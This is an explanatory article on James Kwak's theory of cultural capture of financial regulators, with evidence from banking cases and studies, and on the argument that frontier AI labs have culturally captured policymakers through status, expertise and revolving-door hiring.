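# Cultural capture: James Kwak's concept and its application to AI labs and policymakers

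## What Kwak meant by cultural capture

Cultural capture occurs when regulators come to favour an industry because they identify with its people, look up to them or know them socially, rather than because the industry has bribed them or made the better argument. James Kwak, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, developed the concept to explain why American agencies loosened the rules on banks in the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Critics now make a similar argument about frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

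### A dispute over late fees

*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) begins with a lawsuit about credit cards. Barbara Smiley, who lived in California, held two cards from Citibank's subsidiary in South Dakota. On one card, the bank charged $15 for each month she failed to make the minimum payment within 25 days of the due date. South Dakota allowed such fees, but Smiley believed California did not, and in 1992 she sued on behalf of herself and other Californian cardholders.

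The case depended on whether a late fee counted as "interest". A federal statute of 1864 lets a national bank charge customers in any state the interest that its home state allows, so if late fees were interest, Californian law did not apply to them. In March 1995, during the litigation, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed a rule that defined interest to include late fees. It adopted the rule in February 1996, less than three months before the Supreme Court heard the case, and it also supported Citibank in court. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia backed Smiley, while fourteen states and the American Bankers Association backed the bank.

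The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Citibank in *Smiley v. Citibank (South Dakota), N. A.* (1996). Under the doctrine of the time, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Smiley's lawyers objected that the OCC had adopted its reading in response to lawsuits like hers. Justice Antonin Scalia called that "irrelevant" because the agency had gone through the full public rulemaking process.

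For Kwak the episode was typical of its period. The Federal Reserve let banks expand into the securities business and declined to enforce consumer protection law against the nonbank subsidiaries of bank holding companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks calculate their capital with their own internal models, which allowed them to borrow more. When the OCC proposed in 2003 to override more state law, it received over 2,700 comment letters. Most of those that were not form letters opposed the plan, but the agency kept the core of it. Several of these policies later contributed to the financial crisis. Many of the officials seem to have sincerely believed that freer financial markets would serve the public, which makes corruption a less convincing explanation for why the agencies kept siding with the industry.

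### Why the record fits strict capture badly

Economists and lawyers usually discuss such agencies in terms of regulatory capture, a theory that the economist George Stigler put into its classic form in 1971. Stigler argued that an industry obtains regulation that works mainly for its benefit, often by keeping competitors out. His examples included state weight limits on trucks and the licensing of occupations. In this tradition, officials respond to self-interest. An agency may depend on fees from the firms it oversees, firms may fund the legislators who control the agency, or an official may hope for a better-paid job in the industry. Kwak calls this material capture.

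Stigler also had a method for detecting capture, which was to see who gained from a law and infer its purpose from that. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the volume that contains Kwak's chapter, reject the method. (The volume bears the date 2014, though writers often cite it as 2013.) They borrow a point from the economist Roger Noll: every regulation shifts income from some people to others, so anyone who goes looking for winners will find them. Their own definition is much stricter. Capture is the process, or its result, by which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging it should therefore

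- give an account of the public interest that others could challenge and show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry pushed for the move deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Kwak finds the editors' definition hard to apply to the pre-crisis record because people disagreed about where the public interest lay. One argument for letting banks charge late payers whatever they liked was that banks would otherwise have to recover their costs by raising the interest rate for all their customers. Another was that freeing banks from fifty different sets of fee rules might make credit cheaper. A critic could reject both arguments and still admit that a reasonable official might have accepted them in 1995.

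Hindsight does not settle the matter either. A sound policy can turn out badly, so the crisis does not prove that deregulation was a mistake. Kwak gives the example of a football team that needs one yard on its last attempt, goes for it and fails. The failure does not show that the team should have kicked. Kwak is still "highly skeptical" that the crisis was a freak accident of this kind, and some decisions are hard to defend on any view. The Office of Thrift Supervision, for example, allowed the lender IndyMac to backdate an injection of capital so that it looked sounder than it was. But such cases are too few to support a judgment about two decades of policy as a whole.

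As Kwak acknowledges, the OCC might have reached its view of late fees without industry influence, simply by interpreting the statute. The Supreme Court's judgment gives this possibility some support, since the Court found the OCC's reading reasonable and saw no reversal of an earlier official position, although it did not ask whether the reading was the best one. The OCC may also side with national banks against the states because Congress set it up to do so. Baxter, in *Understanding Regulatory Capture*, recalls that Congress created the agency in the 1860s to build up a system of national banks, which the Supreme Court described in 1873 as "national favourites".

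### The definition

Kwak sets aside the question of whether the agencies were captured and asks how the industry got its way so often. Most theories assume that regulators act rationally, either for personal gain or to do what they think is right. Kwak adds that regulators, like other people, also pick up beliefs for reasons unrelated to evidence or reward. Cultural capture is industry influence through three such channels, group identity, status and relationships. It is "cultural" because it works through unstated, shared understandings of the world, and "capture" because it can lead to the same decisions as a bribe. Kwak writes about agencies but notes that the ideas could apply to other parts of government.

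Kwak's cultural capture concerns how a regulator's dealings with an industry affect its judgement, beyond the effect of the arguments the industry makes. A regulator who changes their mind because the industry presented good data has not been culturally captured. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the volume's editors, Moss and Carpenter, describe a culturally captured regulator as one whom an industry has so thoroughly persuaded of its worldview that serving the industry looks like serving the public. They wonder whether "corruption" is even the right word for this. Their description is broader than Kwak's because it would also cover a regulator whom the industry had persuaded fairly.

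Kwak's concept of cultural capture is broader than capture in the strict sense. It can amount to strict capture if an industry sets out to win its regulators' sympathies and they abandon a clear public interest as a result. It also covers cases where several policies are defensible and sympathy for the industry decides which one regulators choose, or where the industry gains some influence without gaining control. Kwak includes these cases because regulators usually face several plausible versions of the public interest. Carpenter and Moss make no such allowance and ask for the same proof as for any other kind of capture. They expect cultural capture to be better suited to weakening rules than to building barriers against competitors, because almost every firm can support lower costs, whereas a barrier helps some firms and hurts others.

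Cultural capture can affect even conscientious officials. Regulators often have to weigh goals that can't be measured on the same scale, such as faster economic growth and fewer personal bankruptcies. Kwak suggests that when the arguments are technical and the evidence is thin, they fall back on proxies: whether they trust the person making the case, or how distinguished its academic supporters are.

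Cultural capture can also make self-interest easier to live with. Kwak draws on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people adjust their beliefs to fit what they do. A regulator may see her job as protecting ordinary people but also stand to gain, in the long run, from staying on good terms with the banks. If she thinks that banks harm consumers, every decision in a bank's favour will trouble her. If she sincerely comes to believe that free markets help consumers, the discomfort goes away and her career prospects stay intact. Kwak adds that such beliefs are hard to dislodge. An official who has absorbed an outlook may not know where it came from, whereas one who sells decisions would switch sides for a higher bid.

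### Earlier versions of the idea

People suspected something like cultural capture long before it had a name. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the older such a body grew, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss see a hint of Kwak's concept in the letter. They also point out that scholars have cited it for decades as evidence of capture, although it contains only a prediction by a man with a stake in the matter.

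Kwak credits several more recent versions of the idea. In 2003 the legal scholars Jon Hanson and David Yosifon wrote of "deep capture", in which powerful interests shape the assumptions of a whole society, including its officials. In 2008 the economist Willem Buiter described part of the Federal Reserve's response to the growing panic as "cognitive regulatory capture", meaning that officials were "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of the firms they oversaw. In 2010 Steven Davidoff, another legal scholar, wrote of "social capture", which is caused by the people regulators associate with. The same year *13 Bankers*, a book by Kwak and the economist Simon Johnson on Wall Street's political power, argued that faith in unrestrained finance had become "cultural capital", an idea that people adopt partly for the prestige it brings.

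These terms overlap, and Baxter treats "deep" and "cultural" capture as the same thing: the habits of an old boys' club whose members share backgrounds and talk mostly to one another. Kwak's chapter differs from earlier work mainly because it separates the influence into distinct channels and links each to experiments in psychology and economics.

### The problem of proof

Kwak recalled in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) that the hardest part of writing the paper was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". Two officials might both oppose new rules on derivatives, one because of reading economists and the other because of years of pleasant dinners with bankers. They vote the same way and give the same reasons, and the second may honestly believe that the view came from reading. An investigator with access to every file in the agency might still be unable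 to tell which official had been influenced by the bankers.

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve for most of the period, illustrates the difficulty. *Incentives and Ideology* (Kwak, 2014) observes that he shared with the Treasury officials Larry Summers and Timothy Geithner a belief that lightly regulated financial markets are good for the economy. Political pressure explains little, because few agencies are as independent as the Federal Reserve and Greenspan was popular in his own right. Kwak borrows another scholar's phrase, "ideological capture", and traces the belief to money, since the industry pays for research, publicity campaigns and lobbying groups that turn ideas it favors into political weapons. This differs from influence through admiration or friendship, but either can produce an official who sincerely holds the industry's views.

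Kwak concedes in the 2014 chapter that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. Academic finance, conservative think tanks and deregulating presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards all pushed in the same direction, and cultural capture probably "lent a helping hand". In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak goes further and "completely" concedes the identification problem, the difficulty of isolating one cause among several. Regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them, and data on social ties, such as whose children go to school together, are hard to find.

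The chapter still has two answers. The first is that "ideology" does not end the inquiry, since beliefs have to come from somewhere and a regulator's work brings more contact with some people than with others. This is right, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because if cultural capture produces sincere belief, evidence of sincerity no longer counts against it. Kwak's second answer is the practical one that a government that guards only against what it can prove will be protected only from bribery. That may justify some precautions, but it doesn't show how large the influence is.

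By the standards of the volume it appeared in, Kwak's chapter offers a plausible mechanism but no proven case. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, warns that an agency's decisions may match an industry's wishes for reasons other than capture, such as political representation or a real overlap between public and private interests. Political representation is a serious alternative explanation here. Kwak reports that the 1999 act that let commercial and investment banks combine passed by 90 votes to 8 in the Senate and 362 to 57 in the House, and a Democratic president signed it. Regulators who relaxed bank rules in those years were doing roughly what the elected government wanted. Kwak could reply that the politicians had been culturally captured too, but he would need separate evidence for that. He also mostly asserts, rather than shows, that sophisticated interest groups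 must be trying to capture regulators this way. The volume's standards are hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss name the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the American airline business, as the case that comes closest, and even there they find the proof "elusive".

In an essay republished by ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a more workable test, which is to treat what Congress wrote into law as the public interest and look for departures from it. Among Kwak's examples, the Federal Reserve's decision not to examine nonbank lenders looks like a departure, because a 1994 act on home loans defined its scope by the terms of the mortgage, regardless of who issued it. The OCC's rule on late fees does not, because the statute left the meaning of "interest" open. Even after finding a clear departure, an investigator would have to determine whether industry pressure caused it and, if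 so, whether that pressure was cultural or material.

In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the volume, Wallach worries more about how people will use the idea, because a charge of capture lets the accuser avoid explaining why a policy is bad. Wallach complains that Kwak credits supporters of strict bank rules with reasons but treats supporters of looser rules as merely influenced. Kwak's definition does not require this unequal treatment, since a regulator's friends and heroes could just as well be consumer advocates, and Kwak grants that the banks' arguments were plausible. But nearly all the financial examples involve influence toward looser rules, and Wallach is right that the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. An official who opposed regulating derivatives out of admiration for bankers might still have been correct, and showing otherwise requires an argument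 about derivatives.

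## How identity, status and relationships influence regulators

Kwak separates group identity, status and relationships using the example of an official at a banking agency who meets a lawyer for a Wall Street investment bank. They went to the same law school, so the official may see her as part of the same group. She earns several times the official's salary, which may make the official look up to her. Their children attend the same school, so the two are likely to meet again. All three influences favour the bank here, but they do not always favour the same side. An official who identifies strongly as a civil servant, and distrusts the interests the lawyer represents, may still see her regularly at school and want to stay on good terms.

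### Group identity

People tend to treat members of their own group better, even when the group is arbitrary. Researchers show this by sorting participants into "minimal groups", at random or by some trivial attribute, and having them play games for money. In one study that Kwak describes, participants gave more money to members of their own group, rewarded them more readily and punished them less. In another, they trusted fellow members more and were more trustworthy toward them.

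The economists Lorenz Goette, David Huffman and Stephan Meier found the same pattern in real groups, the platoons of an officer training programme in the Swiss army. Trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than other trainees, and behaved more reliably towards them. The army had assigned them to platoons at random, so shared backgrounds could not explain the result. A regulator could favour bankers in the same way without intending to, by giving more credence to information from people who seem like her.

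Identity also affects how people think they ought to behave. The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton treat it as a source of utility, or satisfaction. In their model, the utility a person gets from belonging to a group depends on the group's social status, how closely she resembles its ideal member, and how well her own and other people's actions match what she expects of the group. Acting out of character therefore lowers her utility, much as losing money does. Kwak applies this to the dispute over late fees. Even if two officials both want ordinary people to be better off, the one who sees herself as a steward of efficient markets will be more open than the one who sees herself as the defender of the "little guy" to the argument that unrestricted fees make credit cheaper.

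Kwak argues that in finance both effects favoured the banks. From 2009 to mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulatory agencies registered as lobbyists. Kwak leaves aside what this implies about regulators' job prospects and stresses that the two sides were the same people at different points in their careers. People who wanted to protect consumers also had little reason to join a banking agency, because no federal agency had that as its main task until Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010. The Federal Reserve focused on growth and inflation, and the other banking agencies on the soundness of banks or of the deposit insurance fund.

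That year, members of the team setting up the new bureau visited a major financial institution. An executive who had flown in from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and explained that they worked for the bank's existing regulator. The anecdote is weak evidence that the regulator identified with the bank, because regulators usually station staff inside large banks and the speaker may only have meant that they worked in the building.

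### Status

The economists Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel gave participants a trivia quiz and then declared some of them "stars", supposedly for their scores but in effect at random. The participants then played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the split is rejected, neither player gets anything. Stars received higher offers. The other players may have thought that people who are good at trivia deserve more money or are more likely to reject a low offer, but Kwak replies that this would still show status in one area affecting behaviour in an unrelated one. In other experiments, high-status players did better in market trading even when everyone could see that the status was random.

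People's tendency to imitate those they look up to matters more for regulation. The economists Cagri Kumru and Lise Vesterlund found that low-status participants in a giving experiment tended to copy high-status participants who had donated first, while high-status participants copied low-status ones less often. Kwak also cites anthropological work on a society that listens to great turtle hunters on public affairs, although hunting skill is no sign of political judgement. Such influence is strongest on subjects that people find hard to learn about for themselves.

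People may imitate their superiors out of deference or because they want to share their status. People will even pay for status. In one experiment where everyone could see how much each participant produced, people spent money to raise their own output or reduce someone else's, although neither affected their earnings.

Finance offered several kinds of status in the years before the crisis. Regulators in New York and Washington saw how much money bankers were making. Some bankers turned their wealth into social standing. Sanford Weill, who created Citigroup, gave several hundred million dollars to Cornell University, which named its medical school after him. Books and films such as *The Bonfire of the Vanities* and *Wall Street* made the business glamorous even as they criticised it. At the peak, financial firms hired 40 percent of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work. Kwak told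 ProMarket that people in Washington were "kind of blown away" by the rich and clever visitors from finance.

The academic prestige of finance is harder to judge. By the 1990s financial economics had become a branch of applied mathematics, and several of its leading figures, including Nobel laureates, promoted efficient markets and financial innovation. Banks wanted to calculate their capital requirements with value-at-risk models, which estimate statistically how much a bank could lose. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics had to choose between these models and an older rule that everyone knew was crude because it treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan. Famous economists supported the new approach, though nobody had tested it properly in practice.

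Kwak concedes that academic support may be a valid sign that a theory is correct. This makes the influence of status hard to isolate, because an official who defers to a Nobel laureate about finance may be acting sensibly. Deference to wealth or glamour fits Kwak's theory better, since neither is evidence that a capital rule will work.

### Relationships

In November 2009 the US Treasury invited a group of bloggers to meet senior officials. One blogger, Steve Randy Waldman, wrote afterwards that he had felt flattered and had left more sympathetic to the officials: "I have been corrupted, a little." He had received no material benefit except cookies. Kwak expects officials to be influenced in the same way when they meet people from the industry. People find it harder to act against someone they know, especially someone who can see what they do and whom they will meet again.

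Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti found that a supermarket cashier's productivity depended on that of the colleagues immediately behind her, who could watch her work, but not if their shifts overlapped little with hers. Kwak infers that cashiers cared what their colleagues thought of them if they would see each other often. Participants in a laboratory trust game likewise cooperated less when their partners could not see what they had done.

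This kind of pressure could also favour consumer advocates, but Kwak thinks it usually helps the industry because regulators share more social ties with the firms they oversee than with the advocates. The Minerals Management Service, which supervised offshore drilling, is an extreme example. One employee in Lake Charles, Louisiana, said almost all of its inspectors had worked for oil companies and some were lifelong friends of industry staff.

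The industry can also keep lobbying for longer. A coalition of hundreds of progressive groups took part while Congress was debating financial reform in 2009–2010, but banks and other large companies were much better able to keep sending people once agencies began turning the new law into detailed rules. Early in 2011, Gary Gensler, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the main American derivatives regulator, discussed 475 meetings from the previous five months and estimated that over 90 percent were with larger institutions or corporations. His estimate shows how unequal access was, but not how access influenced officials. Officials who hear mostly one side may come to agree with it because they have heard its arguments more often, even if they feel no personal attachment to the people making them.

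### When the influence should be strongest

Group loyalty, admiration and friendship are permanent features of human life, so they cannot explain on their own why regulators became more lenient when they did. Kwak's answer is that conditions in finance made them more powerful. New products outran the existing rules, growing complexity left officials more dependent on proxies, lobbying budgets had been rising since the 1970s, and the gap between bankers' pay and officials' pay widened. In general, he expects cultural capture to matter most when

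- industry representatives and regulators are very similar;
- the industry has a notable social purpose with which regulators can identify;
- the industry has high social, cultural or intellectual status;
- the two sides have many social connections;
- the issues are technically complex, and it is unclear who benefits from each policy.

Cultural capture should also matter more where bribes and their legal equivalents are hard to use, because an industry that can buy a decision has less need for regulators' sympathy.

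Kwak uses the Environmental Protection Agency as a contrasting case. People who apply to work there probably have strong views about protecting the environment, so the way they see their job distances them from the companies they regulate. On some issues, environmental organisations are also large enough to face industry on more equal terms. Some critics even accuse the agency of being captured by environmentalists. The agency's work is highly technical, which suggests that complexity alone is not enough to cause capture by industry. But this explanation relies on staff being motivated by their environmental views, and the legal scholars Nicholas Bagley and Richard Revesz argue that officials care less about ideology than about their careers, the quality of their work and professional norms.

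### Inside the New York Fed

Because experimenters can assign groups and status at random, they can be fairly confident that these caused the behaviour they observed. But players in these games only divide money or decide whether to trust a partner, while regulators interpret statutes, read evidence from both sides and answer to superiors, courts and politicians. The games show that people are more generous and trusting towards some people than others, but not that this favouritism would change anyone's view on a policy question such as capital requirements. The effects could be weaker in an agency, where professional duties may counteract them, or stronger, because the relationships last for years. Only evidence about working regulators can settle this, and it is much harder to separate the causes in that setting.

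Some of the most detailed evidence comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many large banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former investment banker, to examine what the New York Fed should learn from the financial crisis. Beim worked with eight senior officers on a confidential report, which the official inquiry into the crisis later published. He found that officers deferred to their superiors and the whole organisation deferred to the banks, which made supervisors slower to find problems and less forceful in following them up. ProPublica reported that one supervisor had told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim refused senior officials' request to remove the remark.

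Beim's own interpretation differs from Kwak's. Beim (2014), in *Testimony of David O. Beim*, told a Senate subcommittee that he had found a "weak form" of capture, in which regulators fail to enforce the rules strictly, but no evidence that the New York Fed put banks' interests ahead of the public's. He attributed this weak form mainly to the hope of a well-paid job at a bank, which is material capture, and to the banks' superior knowledge. Around 1980, when Beim ran investment banking at Bankers Trust, a team from the New York Fed asked him to explain swaps, a basic kind of derivative. After several hours of explanation, they still had only an elementary understanding. Beim argued that regulators need bankers to explain what the banks' data mean, and that a confrontational examiner will get the data without the explanation.

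Beim's explanation was closer to Kwak's when he told ProPublica that some of the deference reflected a natural wish to get along with people one sees every day. The New York Fed tries to move examiners every few years for this reason.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in bank compliance, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as one of the outspoken experts Beim had recommended hiring. She worked on the team stationed at Goldman Sachs, and the Fed fired her after seven months. ProPublica based its September 2014 report on about 46 hours of meetings she had secretly recorded.

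Many of the recordings concern a transaction between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander. Goldman charged a fee to hold some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, which reduced the capital Santander needed. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady". Segarra found a clause that appeared to require Goldman to obtain a statement of "no objection" from the New York Fed. When a Goldman executive said the clause was there for the firm's own benefit, the examiners moved on. One of them later worried that too much pressure would discourage Goldman from volunteering information, and suggested assuring the bank that their questions were not necessarily criticism.

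Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. Specialists stationed at other banks agreed with her. Silva pointed to a section of Goldman's code of conduct and pressed her to change the finding. Another manager had already told her that she was too "transactional" and should be more "relational". She refused to change the finding, and a week later Silva dismissed her. The New York Fed says it did so purely because of her performance, and Goldman says it has long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts. A judge threw out her lawsuit without ruling on the merits.

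The recordings are good evidence of deference but fit several explanations of it. Silva held back over Santander partly because the New York Fed's general counsel had warned him against claiming powers the Fed did not have. He also told his team that the panic of 2008, when he had been sick in the office bathroom, still influenced his thinking. That sounds more like fear of another collapse than admiration for bankers. He also complained that Goldman's executives "weren't thinking as Americans" when they balked at helping to save Lehman Brothers. Silva left for GE Capital in 2013, and Beim asked how he could not have had such a job in the back of his mind.

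Segarra's case fits poorly with the revolving-door explanation. She had worked for three banks and interviewed at Goldman several times, yet she was the examiner least willing to give way. The advice to be more "relational" was mostly about her colleagues rather than Goldman. This is still consistent with Kwak's theory if her colleagues had already absorbed the bank's outlook, but the recordings do not show where their outlook came from.

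### Tests on larger groups

A few researchers have looked for such effects across many officials. The political scientist Jeffrey Cohen studied Federal Communications Commission decisions from 1955 to 1974 and found that commissioners who had worked in the industry supported its interests more often. His study is more relevant than any laboratory game because it covers actual decisions, but it doesn't distinguish loyalty from expertise or from opinions the commissioners already held. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2022) describe the same ambiguity in banking, where former bankers may bring a supervisor both useful knowledge and lingering friendships.

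Other results count against the idea that regulators go easy on banks in the hope of a job. If they did, fewer regulators should move to the private sector when their agency is being strict. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested this using the careers of 34,064 current and former American bank regulators, collected from a professional networking site. They measured strictness by counting severe penalties, such as cease-and-desist orders, in each state and year. Slightly more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. One possible reason is that strict enforcement makes a regulator's knowledge more valuable to banks.

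Lucca and colleagues also found that staff moved between regulators and private employers less than half as often as private-sector workers changed jobs. Kwak's picture of regulators and lobbyists as the same people may therefore exaggerate how often ordinary staff switch sides. However, regulators were leaving sooner. About 88 percent of people who entered regulation in 1988 stayed for at least three years, against 64 percent of those who entered two decades later. The economists, one of whom worked at the New York Fed, do not regard their test as conclusive. It mainly concerns material capture, since career records do not show whom a regulator admires or identifies with.

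Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, tested the identity channel directly. They analysed anonymous survey answers from 254 supervisors at the Dutch central bank, where both of them worked, and at the Dutch financial markets authority. Supervisors rated their agreement with statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". Those who had spent longer in the industry identified with it more, but the effect was modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.18, where 0 means no relationship). Those who had served longer as supervisors also identified with it slightly more (0.14), as Kwak would expect if contact with the industry breeds sympathy, although Veltrop and de Haan report no such link in their discussion.

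Supervisors who identified more strongly with the industry tended to have lower job performance scores, with a coefficient of −0.17. The simple correlation was only −0.05, which was not statistically significant, and the negative effect emerges mainly after adjusting for how strongly supervisors identified with their own profession. The performance measure is also weak. Because the survey was anonymous, supervisors had to guess how their boss would rate them on statements such as "adequately completes assigned duties", and the average answer was about 6 out of 7. Veltrop and de Haan interpret low scores as a sign of capture, but they had no data on whether any supervisor had treated a bank leniently, and a captured supervisor in a captured agency might well get an excellent rating.

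The Dutch survey offers some support for Kwak's contrast with the Environmental Protection Agency. Identifying with the financial sector was associated with lower self-rated performance among supervisors with a weak professional identity, but made no clear difference among those who saw the job as an important part of who they were.

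## The argument that frontier labs have culturally captured AI policymakers

Years before ChatGPT, ProMarket asked Kwak whether cultural capture could also occur in technology. He thought it likely, because people see technology as the future and because the subject is technical enough that officials tend to accept what special interests tell them. But he said technology companies often face established opponents. For example, many of them wanted net neutrality, which stops internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest, and telecom companies opposed it. High finance had no such opponent during the housing boom, because its visible effect was to help more people own homes, which both the Clinton and Bush administrations wanted.

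AI companies have many potential opponents. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, healthcare, financial services, lawyers and media companies among the groups whose interests AI threatens, any of which might try to sway a central regulator. This should make AI policy less one-sided than bank regulation was, at least on subjects such as copyright, where the other side has its own trade associations. On other subjects, such as how carefully labs test their models, the opposing group is mostly the general public, which is much harder to organise.

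### How AI compares with finance

Technical complexity fits AI best of the five conditions under which Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who know how little they understand and turn to the dominant technology companies for expertise, although those companies have a stake in the answer. It is also often unclear who gains from a policy. A licence requirement for powerful models might protect the public or the few companies that could afford to comply.

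The industry also has a social purpose that officials can share. At a Senate hearing in 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of tools that might one day help cure cancer and tackle climate change. Other witnesses and senators presented AI as a matter of American leadership and values. Finance once benefited from a similar belief. Kwak told ProMarket that many people saw finance as an American success story at a time when China was outcompeting the United States in traditional industries.

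Kwak's point about status also fits AI companies fairly well. He thinks Americans tend to assume that anyone who has made a fortune must have sound opinions on other subjects, and the leaders of AI companies are rich and famous. Most Americans worry about AI's growing role in society, so these leaders' public standing is more mixed, but cultural capture depends on what officials think of them.

Social connections between labs and governments have multiplied, as the job moves described below show. Of Kwak's mechanisms, group identity fits least well, because many legislators regard AI engineers as quite unlike themselves, with knowledge they lack. That gap may, however, strengthen the influence of status.

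### What experts said in early 2024

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts which kinds of influence they saw in practice. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. The interviewees were one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics or researchers, and ten people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a philanthropic foundation, four of them in Europe. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a table of ways in which industries influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

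Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence on academics in 10 and control of information in 9. Status came up in 7, and group identity and relationships in 3 to 6 each. These counts probably overstate how often interviewees would have mentioned each one unprompted, because they were choosing from a list.

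Interviewees' comments about status resemble Kwak's account of finance. One said that elected officials want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as "old" and claim that only "the builders" really understand AI. On relationships, an interviewee partly attributed a major AI company's strong influence to one executive's many friendships and outgoing manner.

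Two of the findings count against the claim that labs have culturally captured policymakers. No interviewee suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry, as Kwak believes they did with finance. When interviewees described the influence of group identity, they mostly meant party loyalty or, in Europe, appeals to national interests on behalf of local companies. Most interviewees also did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was captured at all, although many worried about how much influence the industry had.

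The second finding weakens the argument less than it seems to. Wei and colleagues define capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. There were few outcomes to judge, because at the time nobody in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. The interviewees also named 14 different goals that regulation should serve, so they had no common standard for judging outcomes. Kwak's concept covers weaker influence than Wei and colleagues' definition does, and the interviewees could consistently have reported such influence and denied capture. Most of them feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and Carpenter and Moss also expect cultural capture to work best when it pushes policy that way.

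The lack of identification is harder to dismiss because it bears directly on one of Kwak's three channels. However, the sample included no serving agency officials, and outsiders may not notice whom a regulator identifies with.

By 2026 people from the technology industry were making American AI policy themselves. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) calls David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, both Silicon Valley figures, key architects of the Trump administration's AI agenda. By June, Sacks had stepped back from daily involvement and Krishnan was preparing to leave. This differs from the process Kwak described, since an official who comes from the industry may already hold its views.

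It also did not protect every lab. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence on government, records that the federal government banned Anthropic's tools in February 2026 after a dispute about ethical guardrails. A letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set off a later confrontation, which ended in the takedown of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Officials who identified with frontier labs as a group would be unlikely to treat a leading lab this way. They might still have favoured Anthropic's competitors, since OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems after the February ban.

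### Former officials at the labs

The most detailed record of personal ties concerns the Biden administration. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior Biden officials who had gone to work in the AI industry by 3 August. Nine days later, the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the total at over 100, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta.

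The group wants to keep these people out of senior posts in any future Democratic administration. It defines the AI industry broadly enough to include consultancies and venture capital firms, and it does not say how many comparable officials went elsewhere. The technology publication Pirate Wires looked at a narrower set of 35 former Biden staffers who had worked on AI policy. It found that most of the top ones had gone to universities and think tanks, while some had joined the industry.

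Companies may hire former officials for what they know as well as whom they know. Two of OpenAI's recruits came from the Commerce Department office that ran a $39 billion programme to expand chip manufacturing, and the Revolving Door Project itself says that such people bring knowledge any AI company would find invaluable. These people have also left government, so their new jobs are little evidence of what their former colleagues believe. The moves would count as cultural capture only if friendship or sympathy changed the decisions of officials who stayed, or if former officials returned to government with the industry's outlook. The group fears the second, but this is a prediction about a future administration.

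Such ties can also backfire. Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* reports that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden staffers irritated people working on AI in the Trump administration. The company later looked for a Republican to run its government relations. This fits the interviewees' view that group identity in AI policy follows party lines. OpenAI seems to have recognized the risk. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports three hires for state policy with ties to both parties. One is Jessica Schumer, who was chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and is the daughter of the Senate minority leader. Her appointment could reflect her experience, her connections or both.

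The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a senior technology adviser in the Biden White House in 2021 and 2022, used a little-known law to hire staff who ultimately pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, which some people consider a conflict of interest. Money, friendship and shared belief are hard to separate in this case. People in the same circle may have agreed about AI before any of them worked in government, which would be enough to explain their later agreement with Anthropic.

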